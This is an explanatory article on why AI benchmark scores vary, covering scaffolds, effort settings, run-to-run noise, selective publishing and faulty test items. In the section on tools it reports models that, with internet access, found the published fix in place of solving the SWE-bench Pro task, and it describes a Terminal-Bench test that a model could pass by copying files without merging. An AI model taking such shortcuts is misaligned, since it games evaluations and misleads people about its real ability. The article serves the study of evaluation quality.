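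Developers' own scores tend to be higher than those from the shared scaffold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a published score of 80.9%, but it scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent in the official run that Willison described in February 2026. The difference is about 20 items, which is larger than many of the gaps between rival models in launch tables.

A scaffold can change even if its name stays the same. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent reads commands out of the model's text, while version 2 has the model call a tool directly, and the SWE-bench team warns that results from the two may not be comparable. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a major upgrade to Epoch's set-up in February 2026 that improved models' scores significantly. Its default graph now leaves out earlier results, because a line joining old and new scores would show progress that came partly from the upgrade.

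### Attempts and missing items

A model may fix a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next, so its score also depends on the number of attempts. The simplest method gives the model one attempt per item. Some scaffolds have the model write several patches and then submit the one that looks best. If a model fixes a certain bug in half of its attempts, it earns the point 50% of the time with one attempt. With three attempts and a perfect way of spotting a good patch, it would earn the point 87.5% of the time. No real scaffold spots good patches perfectly, because it has no access to the hidden tests, but extra attempts still raise both the score and the cost of running the model.

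Brand and Denain consider the single-attempt score closer to what people experience in tools like Claude Code. Running the whole test five times, with one attempt per problem each time, and averaging the results makes the score steadier but doesn't raise it on average.

Some published scores cover fewer than 500 items. OpenAI ran 477 for o3 and o4-mini because it had trouble getting the rest to work on its systems, and it used 477 again for GPT-5. Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then later fixed the problems with the other 11 and ran all 500. Epoch AI leaves out 16, some because their tests need internet access, which Epoch blocks to prevent cheating.

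Leaving out 23 items seems to have little effect on scores in practice, though it could matter a good deal. Epoch AI calculated that leaving out its 16 items would change GPT-5 Mini's score on the official leaderboard from 59.9% to 59.8%. The possible range is wider. A model that solves 358 of 477 items scores 75.1%, but its score on the full test would be 71.6% if it failed all the missing items and 76.2% if it solved them all.

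A reader can sometimes tell from a score that it was averaged over several runs or that some items were left out. Each of the 500 items is worth 0.2 percentage points, so a single run of the full test can give 80.8% (404 items solved) or 81.0% (405 items solved), but not 80.9%. Opus 4.5's 80.9% must therefore be an average over several runs or a score on part of the test. The scores in Vals AI's table are all multiples of 0.2, as they would be if the firm ran each model once on all 500 items.

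### The record from 2023 to 2026

Claude 2 set the first record, 1.96%, in October 2023 on the original set of 2,294 items. By August 2024, the best systems had reached 20% on that set. OpenAI released the Verified subset the same month, with GPT-4o's 33.2% as the starting score. Part of the rise from 2% to 33% in less than a year therefore came from better scaffolds and from removing bad items.

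Progress on SWE-bench Verified was fast at first and then slowed. The record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI questioned whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the test, and concluded that many of the items were faulty and that models had seen some of the solutions in training. On 23 February it announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the test, and it urged other developers to do the same.

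Anthropic kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and the record soon jumped. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 87.6% and Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9%. In April 2026, Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, called the test saturated at 93.9% in a Hacker News discussion, *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Press added that developers who had not reached that score still had room to improve.

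The latest record is 97.0% (485 of the 500 items), which Vals AI reported for Claude Opus 5 on 1 September 2026. Opus 5 used mini-SWE-agent, so this record doesn't depend on a special scaffold. The model left 15 items unsolved, far fewer than the 82 that OpenAI's audit had judged faulty, so the most recent increases in the score are hard to interpret as gains in programming skill.

By then the test also barely distinguished the leading models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, in second place, solved three fewer items than Opus 5, and the top nine models were within four percentage points of each other. Prices differed much more. At Vals AI's average cost per item, a full run costs about $645 with Opus 5 and about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and no longer runs new models on it, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

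### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a successor from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) keeps the procedure of an issue, a patch and two kinds of hidden test, but changes the items in four main ways.

SWE-Bench Pro tasks require larger code changes than those in SWE-bench Verified. Their reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, and every one changes at least ten lines. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

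The code is more varied than in the older test, where Django dominates the score. The 1,865 items come from 41 projects in several programming languages, with at most about 100 from any one project.

Anyone can download 731 of the test's items, but Scale AI keeps another 858 in reserve, and a further 276 come from the private code of 18 startups. A much higher score on the public items than on the reserved ones would suggest that a model's developer had tuned it to the public set. For the public and reserved sets, Deng and colleagues chose projects with licences such as the GPL, which generally require anyone who distributes software built on the code to share it on the same terms. They expected this to discourage companies from training on the code.

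The instructions are also much more detailed. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements and, where needed, the names of functions that the hidden tests call. One item asks for Google Books to be added as another source of information in Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements include the new function's name, stage_from_google_books, because a test depends on that name and would fail a good solution that used a different one.

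In runs with a spending limit, GPT-5 at high effort solved 25.9% of the public items with these additions and 8.4% with the problem description alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions. Some of it may also come from models misjudging what the users wanted. Working out what users want is part of a programmer's job, but the additions largely remove the need for it, so SWE-bench Pro, unlike FrontierCode, tests whether a model can carry out a detailed specification.

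OpenAI reported that the record on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points. The low starting point exaggerates the gain. The 23.3% is GPT-5's score at medium effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per item. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under the same limits but 41.8% in the main results of the same paper, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 43.6%. Measured from 43.6%, the record rose by about 37 points.

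Tech Jack Solutions (2026) attributes the end point of 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 on Anthropic's own scaffold, whereas Deng and colleagues ran every model on a scaffold called SWE-Agent. Some of the remaining rise may therefore come from the change of scaffold. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, avoids this problem on its public dashboard by running all models on a single command-line scaffold, as it describes in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

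In the original paper, models scored much lower on the startups' private code. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, solved 17.8% of those items, and GPT-5 at high effort solved 15.7%. Private code may be harder, or models may do better on public projects because those projects were in their training data.

Later in 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items in SWE-bench Pro were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

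## How run settings and chance move a score

Two evaluators who give the same model the same test can get different scores. Changing the scaffold can shift a SWE-bench Verified score by more than ten points. Evaluators also make many smaller choices that launch tables usually don't show, from the wording of the prompt to the amount of memory on the test machine. Scores vary by chance even between runs with identical settings, and a developer who does many runs can publish the best one.

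### Prompt and temperature

Prompt wording now has little effect on scores in simple tests, though it mattered more for older models. Epoch AI ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but scores from repeated runs with the same setup varied about as much, so the spread may be due entirely to chance. Wording can matter much more on tests where the model works through a scaffold.

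Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. At zero, the model always takes the token it rates most likely. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compared temperatures on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview, an open model trained for coding, solved 31.4% of the items at temperature 1 and 20.4% at zero. Mistral's Devstral-2 scored 63.5% at its usual temperature of 0.2 and 63.8% at zero. This was a much smaller change in temperature than for DeepSWE-preview, so the result doesn't show that Devstral-2 is insensitive to temperature in general.

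### Reasoning effort and cost

Claude Fable 5.2 scored 8 points higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on FrontierCode 2.0, but Fable ran at Xhigh effort and Carbon at Medium. It is unclear how much of that gap Carbon would have closed at a higher setting.

Carbon might even have done worse, as Fable did at Max. Anthropic reported that going from Xhigh to Max lowered Fable's score by 3.4 points, to 45.7%, and raised the average cost from $14.19 to $44.70 a task. Some of the drop may be chance, but Max doesn't seem worth paying for on this test.

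Fable 5, an earlier model, also did best below its top effort setting on Vending-Bench, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business. Anthropic first reported that Fable 5 peaked at max effort, then corrected this to high effort two days later in its *System Card* (2026) for the model.

Evaluators who want the highest score still tend to choose the top setting. Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5.2 at Max for its Intelligence Index, where the model came first. It took 44 minutes per task (the median for similar models was 13) and wrote 275 million tokens (the median was 73 million). FrontierCode 2.0 is one of the nine tests in the index, so Fable might have scored higher on that test at Xhigh.

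Cost per task is more informative than price per token. Fable's tokens cost twice as much as Claude Opus 5.5's, but Franzen reports that Opus at Max effort averaged $12.82 per task on FrontierCode 2.0, about twice as much as Fable at High effort, for a nearly identical score.

### Tools, hosts and machines

Access to tools can change a score more than any of these settings. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tested models on SWE-bench Pro without restrictions, and then with internet access restricted and the project's change history sealed. Under the restrictions, the score of Claude Opus 4.8 at Max effort fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Without them, the models had often found the published fix instead of working one out.

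An evaluator's software sends requests to a model and receives answers through an interface called an API. Most companies accept requests in one standard format, but a developer's own format may get better results from its model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer format. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a test of customer service. These formats likely help because they can return the model's earlier reasoning to it at each step. Both companies have an interest in promoting their own interfaces, and the two figures differ too much for either to reliably predict the effect on another model or test.

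Anyone can download an open model, so many companies host copies of the same one. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, averaging four runs for each. Every model's score varied between hosts, though by different amounts. Some hosts rejected requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or unfinished answers, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. One service that forwards requests failed to pass the reasoning effort setting correctly to Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss performed equally well at all three effort levels.

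Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong. It normally reruns a test until the errors are gone, so the hosts' faults would usually distort a published score less. These faults affect new models most, because hosts need time to fix their software. For example, hosts served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Unfortunately, people most want independent scores in the first days after a release.

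The computer that runs the model's code also affects the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic kept the model, scaffold and tasks the same and varied only how strictly it enforced the recommended amounts.

Under strict enforcement, the system shut down a task's container if it exceeded the recommended resources, even briefly. These shutdowns and other infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of attempts. With three times the recommended resources, the error rate fell to 2.1%, but the score barely changed, because most of the interrupted attempts would have failed anyway.

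With no limit, the error rate fell to 0.5% and the score was 6 percentage points higher than under strict enforcement. Most of this gain came from attempts that the extra memory made possible. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large set of data science packages. Under tight limits, the machine runs out of memory before they have written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. The choice of limit therefore favours one of two valid programming styles.

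The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they did not measure this.

Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 percentage points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. This rule of thumb is based on two coding tests, mostly with Anthropic's own models, but it is a reasonable starting point for any test in which a model works on a computer. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.5-point lead over Fable 5.2 in business automation is below this threshold, and Fable's 4.4-point lead over GPT-6 Astra on FrontierSWE v2 is above it.

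### The margin of error

Two runs with the same settings can get different scores. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, running each ten times on all 500 items of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination.

Runs varied even at temperature zero. The computers that run language models handle many requests in parallel, which can cause tiny rounding differences, and occasionally one of these changes which token the model picks. The runs usually diverged within the first few percent of their text. After that, a model may read different files and write a different fix. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the items on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% all five times.

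The choice of questions is another source of chance. A benchmark contains only some of the questions its creators could have asked, and a different selection might have suited a model better or worse. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool. The aim is to estimate the score a model would get on the whole pool, and the standard error measures how far the observed score typically falls from that one. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, with one attempt at each, then:

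standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a score of 80% on 500 items, p(1 − p) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed score, here about 3.5 points, will include the score on the whole pool about 95% of the time.

| Test | Items | Score | Standard error | 95% range |
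|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80% | 1.8 points | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 77% | 3.0 points | 71.1% to 82.9% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, private problems | 41 | 87.8% (36 right) | 5.1 points | 77.8% to 97.8% |

On FrontierMath Tier 4, a model that solves 36 problems scores 87.8% and one that solves 34 scores 82.9%, so a difference of only two problems changes the score by almost five points.

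The formula becomes unreliable when a test has few questions and the score is near 0% or 100%. For GPT-6 Astra's 40 out of 41 on Tier 4, it gives a range that extends above 100%. A method designed for such cases gives a range of about 87% to 99.9%.

Running the test several times and averaging the results reduces the part of the margin that comes from chance in the model's answers, but not the part that comes from the choice of questions. Miller works through an example in which the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial for the model. Two answers per question reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds, so the standard error can shrink by at most about 42%. Someone who only cares how models do on these exact questions can ignore chance in how they were chosen, and enough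 reruns will make the remaining margin as small as needed.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier results because doing so can change the score itself. Suppose a model takes a true-or-false test, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across the questions from one third to certainty. At temperature 1, it scores 67% on average. At temperature 0, it always gives its more probable answer, which is right on 75% of the questions, so the score rises although the model itself has not changed.

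The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. In a reading test with several questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard errors on one such test, DROP. Nearly half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified come from a single project, Django, so its true margin is probably also wider than 3.5 points.

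### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A solves 400 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified and model B solves 390, a lead of 2 percentage points. Each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If the scores had come from separate sets of items, the standard error of the lead would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or about 2.6 points, and chance alone could easily produce a 2-point lead.

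But both models took the same test, so an evaluator can compare them item by item. Miller recommends this paired comparison whenever the individual results are available. Suppose both models solved 375 of the items and both failed 85. Those 460 items don't help separate the models. Of the other 40, A alone solved 25 and B alone solved 15.

The standard error of the lead is roughly the square root of 40, divided by 500, or about 1.3 points. That is half the earlier figure, because hard items tend to be hard for both models and the paired comparison removes this shared difficulty. The 95% range for A's lead runs from about −0.5 to +4.5 points, which still includes zero, so B may be the better model. A fair coin tossed 40 times will split at least as unevenly as 25 to 15 about 15% of the time. A split of 27 to 13, a lead of 2.8 points, would have ruled out a tie at the usual 95% level.

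Launch tables give only total scores, so readers cannot make a paired comparison. Miller asks developers to publish the differences between models with their standard errors.

Evaluators can use the same mathematics to check, before running a test, whether it has enough questions to be useful. Under Miller's assumptions, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points between two models. A test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, can reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, or 7.5 points if each answers ten times. These figures depend on how closely question difficulty matches between the two models, but many gaps in launch tables are far smaller than 7.5 points.

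### Picking the best of several tries

Error bars don't account for a developer's choice of which result to publish. Suppose a company has ten equally good variants of a model, tests each once and publishes the highest score. On average, the highest of the ten scores is about 1.5 standard deviations of run-to-run noise above their mean. Several of the combinations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With that much noise, the company would gain about 2.3 points on average without improving the model.

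Private testing on Chatbot Arena led to a public dispute in 2025. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers could test many variants in private and publish only the best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site.

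Singh and colleagues measured the effect of chance by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the leaderboard's operators. One copy was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. A 17-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of votes, so a small amount of luck was enough to move a model past four others. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model were rated 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

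LMArena disputed several of these claims in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It also argued that the identical copies' ratings had overlapping margins of error and so were not meaningfully different.

That is true, but it supports Singh and colleagues' point, because the copies were equally good and a developer allowed to hide one could still have taken the higher place.

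LMArena has a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit of private testing and gave inconsistent results, about 50 points for 20 variants in one passage and about 100 points for ten in another. LMArena pointed out that such figures depend on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The margins on Cohere's identical copies, roughly 20 points either way, suggest a larger gain. They imply a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 20 points above the average. LMArena's estimate may be lower because it assumed more votes for each variant.

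The gain also fades, because visitors keep voting after the developer has chosen a variant, and the new votes played no part in that choice. LMArena said it would mark a model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. A fixed benchmark has no such correction, so a lucky score stays in the table unless someone runs the test again.

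Fresh votes can't correct for a developer tuning a model to voters' tastes. LMArena welcomes private testing if it helps developers find their best model, but Singh and colleagues worry that "best" may come to mean best at winning votes on the site. They trained a model on increasing amounts of Chatbot Arena data, and its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't show how much the model would have gained with human voters.

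A leaderboard can also favour lucky scores even when nobody hides results. If many models of similar ability take a test, the one in first place has probably had some good luck. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated the size of this "winner's curse" on a SWE-bench Verified leaderboard with 173 entries, each a model paired with a scaffold. They drew 268 tasks at random, ranked the entries by their scores on those tasks, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full test. They repeated this 5,000 times and scaled the average to a test of 500 tasks.

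The two models tied for first place scored 79.2%, which Xu and colleagues estimated was 0.9 points too high. Thirteen models were close enough to share the top tier. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the random draws, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%. The overestimate comes from chance rather than leaked answers, so keeping the questions private would not have prevented it.

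The record on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Increases that small are weak evidence that the new leader was better. Those seven records aren't necessarily spurious, though, because the previous leader's score was probably inflated too, so the two errors partly cancel.

### Company scores and independent scores

Companies have many ways to raise a score, but when Epoch AI compared published GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models, each from a different developer, it found no statistically significant difference for any of them. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, for example, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap in a developer's favour was for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, with a published score of 69.8% and 67.0% in Epoch AI's run. Mistral Large scored higher in Epoch AI's run (51.3%) than in its published result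 (48.6%), though the published figure came from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed.

The published scores were higher for six of the eight models, but the average difference was only 0.7 points. Large, systematic exaggeration would have shown up, though a smaller exaggeration by one company might not have. The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so only a gap of about 4 to 6 points or more would have been significant.

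GPQA Diamond also gives evaluators unusually few settings to choose, because its questions are multiple-choice and it uses no scaffold. Evaluators have many more to choose on SWE-bench Verified, where Anthropic's published score for Claude Opus 4.5 was about four points higher than the model's score on the shared scaffold.

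## Wrong answer keys and faulty tests

Running a test many times averages out chance but doesn't correct a wrong answer key. An item is faulty if its answer key, wording or tests are wrong, so that good answers fail or bad ones pass. Recent checks of well-known benchmarks have found faults in about 2% to more than 40% of the items.

Most known faults in answer keys and tests lower scores. There may be many more that raise scores and haven't been found, because people usually recheck only the answers marked wrong.

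### How an item goes wrong

SWE-bench Verified grades a model's patch with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. These tests can depend on details that nobody told the model.

One example from OpenAI is pylint-4551. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and it includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of software's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes declaring what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new helper function, get_annotation. That name doesn't appear in the user's report, but the hidden test file imports the function by name. If a model solves the problem with a helper called anything else, it fails because Python can't load the test file to run the tests.

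The hidden tests for the item sympy-18199 reject good patches for another reason. SymPy is an algebra library, and its function nthroot_mod looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. A user reported that the function leaves out the solution zero when p divides a exactly. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also dealt with two other issues. The tests cover all three issues, but the model gets the description of only this one. OpenAI often saw models fix the missing zero correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

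An item's wording can also contradict its tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* cites a SWE-bench Pro item, taken from the Open Library project, whose description specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

In mathematics, the reference answer may be wrong or incomplete. One problem in Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems, asks for every pair of positive whole numbers m and n such that mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but (9, 2) also works, since 9 × 2 − 1 = 17 and 9² + 2² = 85 = 5 × 17. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, found that GPT-5 gave the complete answer and that a grader following the key marked it wrong.

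All of these faults lower scores, unless a model happens to guess the hidden function name or makes the same mistake as the key. Tests that check too little raise scores. In a Terminal-Bench 2.0 task called fix-git, a model has to recover lost changes to a website from the project's history and merge them into the main version. Copies of the finished files sit in a folder the model can open, and the tests check only the contents of the website's files. A model could pass by copying the files across without merging anything, as the blogger jonathanpgabor points out in *Every Benchmark is Broken*. In another task, regex-log, the reference solution breaks the instructions by accepting some badly written internet addresses, and no test includes such an address.

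### SWE-bench Verified: an audit of failures

For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 items that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged.

The engineers judged 82 of the 138 items (59.4%) faulty. In 49 of these, the tests required specific implementation details, as in the pylint example. In 26, the tests covered features that weren't in the description, and the other seven had assorted problems. The engineers found no serious fault in the remaining 56 items, where o3 wasn't reliable enough.

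The audit found faults in 82 of the benchmark's 500 items, or 16.4%. The 59.4% figure is the share of the 138 audited items that were faulty. The model o3 consistently solved the other 362 items, which it could hardly have done if their tests rejected most good patches. The true share of items with unfair tests is therefore probably not much higher than 16.4%.

The same choice of items hides the opposite fault. If a test accepts an incomplete patch, o3 passes every time and the item never reaches the reviewers. Suppose a benchmark has 80 items that reject good patches and 80 that accept bad ones. An audit of failures would find most of the first 80 and almost none of the others. Its readers would conclude that the benchmark understates what models can do, even though the two kinds of error might roughly cancel out. METR found that maintainers would reject many patches that pass SWE-bench's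 tests, which suggests that the second group is not small.

Reviewing a random sample of items, including ones that models pass, would avoid both problems. If reviewers checked 100 randomly chosen items and found 16 faulty, the true fault rate would probably lie between about 9% and 23%. Checking that many items takes a lot of work and still gives an imprecise estimate, which may be why auditors prefer to start with items that look suspicious.

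OpenAI's 2024 review missed at least 82 faulty items, even though three developers checked each item. The later auditors had the advantage of knowing which items a strong model kept failing. A reviewer who reads only the description and the tests may not notice that the tests require a particular function name until somebody writes a good patch that doesn't use it.

### SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0

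OpenAI audited the 731 public items in SWE-bench Pro later in 2026 and estimated that about 30% were broken, even though the benchmark's detailed requirements should have prevented faults like the pylint one.

This time OpenAI screened the whole public set. An automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 items. OpenAI then had those items reviewed in two ways:

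- Investigator agents built on Codex examined each item with access to the project's code. They could run the tests and check whether a seemingly missing requirement was obvious from nearby code. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This route found 200 broken items, or 27.4% of the public set.
- Five software engineers reviewed each item. They formed a judgment from the description, the tests and the gold patch before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken items, or 34.1%.

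Neither review covered the 445 items that passed the filter, so both figures leave out any faults the filter missed. But the engineers reviewed only items already suspected of faults, which may have made them more inclined to find them.

The two groups differed most over tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's items (about 69), and the agents in 4.1% (about 30). The engineers' estimate of the share of items with faults that raise scores is therefore more than double the agents' estimate.

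OpenAI attributes many of the faults to the way items were collected for SWE-bench and its successor. Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one change, often after a long discussion, and have no reason to make them fair to every other possible solution. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write benchmarks specifically for testing models. It withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and did not name a replacement.

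Tasks written specially for models can also have faulty tests. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave each task an average of three hours of human review and had an AI agent try to cheat on every task so that loopholes could be closed. jonathanpgabor then gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task.

Claude gave fourteen tasks a 3 and one task, fix-git, a 2. jonathanpgabor checked these fifteen by hand, rejected two of the complaints, and lacked the expertise to judge three more, which leaves ten tasks with real problems. In one of the rejected complaints, Claude objected that the tests required only 90% accuracy, but the instructions gave the same threshold. This audit is much smaller than OpenAI's and depends on one person's judgment, but it directly targeted the weak tests that an audit of failures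 misses.

### FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and MMLU

Benchmarks written by experts also contain errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch said most of the flags were probably right, but it completed a human review before publishing new scores. The final figure, in June, was 42%, so the full review must have found errors that the first flags had missed.

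According to its changelog, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems in the new version and removed another 12. These changes affected 19 of the 50 problems (38%) in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and 128 of the 300 (43%) in Tiers 1–3.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (12 June 2026) describes the errors in FrontierMath as "small but critical". The grader looks only at the final answer, so if a problem's author drops a factor of two near the end of a long derivation, a model that solves the problem correctly gets zero. All models scored higher on the corrected version, but their rankings stayed similar.

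Humanity's Last Exam drew on more than 1,000 subject experts and offered $500,000 in prizes, but FutureHouse concluded in a 2025 review that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. That estimate doesn't extend to the whole exam, 41% of which is mathematics. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the exam among its legacy tests and uses HLE-Diamond in its index instead.

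MMLU, the older multiple-choice exam, has a much lower known error rate. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 of the exam's questions to 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, and the key was wrong in all 63.

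One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when an American buys a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had found 34 of the 63 wrong keys and corrected 51 others in the same set of questions. This brings the known total to 114, or about 2% of the set.

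### When the grader is wrong

An item can be perfectly sound and still get the wrong mark, because a language model that grades answers makes mistakes of its own.

Ballon and colleagues separated the two problems on Omni-MATH. First, a mathematician went through all 4,428 problem statements twice. The revised set, Omni-MATH-2, changes 647 of them in some way, though many of the changes only fixed formatting. It also labels 247 problems as unsuited to automatic grading against a key:

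| Problem type | Number | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a proof | 115 | The grader sees a short reference answer such as "Proven" and ignores the argument |
| Relies on an image | 61 | The image is often missing |
| Asks for an estimate | 54 | The contest gave credit for a close answer, but the grader wants an exact one |
| Should be deleted | 25 | The problem is empty, a duplicate or contains its own solution, for example |

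(A few problems have more than one label, so the rows add up to more than 247.)

For 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that it didn't have enough information. One grading model marked all 28 replies wrong, and the other marked 27 wrong. On an estimation problem, GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 of 20 points in the original contest, but the grader gave it none.

Ballon and colleagues then set those problems aside and had two models grade the same answers to the other 4,181. Omni-Judge is a small model that Omni-MATH's creators trained for the job, and GPT-5 mini is a general model from OpenAI. The two models disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 came from faults in the problems or keys that the cleaning had missed. In the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, mostly because it couldn't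 tell whether two expressions were equal. It rejected one correct answer because the fraction was in a different form from the key's.

The 96.4% applies only to disagreements, and Omni-Judge's overall error rate was far lower. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge misgraded about 7% of GPT-5's answers, which is still larger than most gaps between leading models. The study can't detect answers that both graders misgraded in the same way.

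### When faults change the ranking

Faults that affect every model equally lower the scores but don't change the ranking. Suppose 147 of 350 problems have wrong keys and no model earns a point on them. Model A solves 180 of the 203 sound problems and model B solves 160. They score 51.4% and 45.7% on the full test, and 88.7% and 78.8% on the sound problems alone. Model A leads either way, but the faulty problems shrink its lead from 9.9 points to 5.7. The test also effectively has only 203 problems, which widens the margin of error.

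Errors in FrontierMath seem to have affected models roughly equally, since correcting them raised the scores and barely changed the rankings. A wrong numerical answer in the key is about equally unfair to any model that solves the problem.

A fault can change the ranking of models if it affects some more than others. One Terminal-Bench 2.0 task mentions "stealing" a neural network's weights. The wording triggered OpenAI's content filter, so OpenAI's model never attempted the task and lost credit that other companies' models may be able to earn.

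Omni-Judge's mistakes also affected models differently. On the hardest quarter of the Omni-MATH problems, it gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score 12.0 points lower than the grader GPT-5 mini did, but it gave Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking a score 3.9 points higher. With GPT-5 mini as the grader, Gemini 3 Pro moved into first place overall. The two graders gave GPT-5 almost the same total score despite 338 disagreements, so the errors in each direction must have nearly cancelled out.

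Graders can also reject correct answers because of their formatting. Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) describes a benchmark where the answer was "$5" and the grader rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". A model's score then depends partly on how it formats its answers. In another case from the same research, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place among the models compared after the researchers revised the test.

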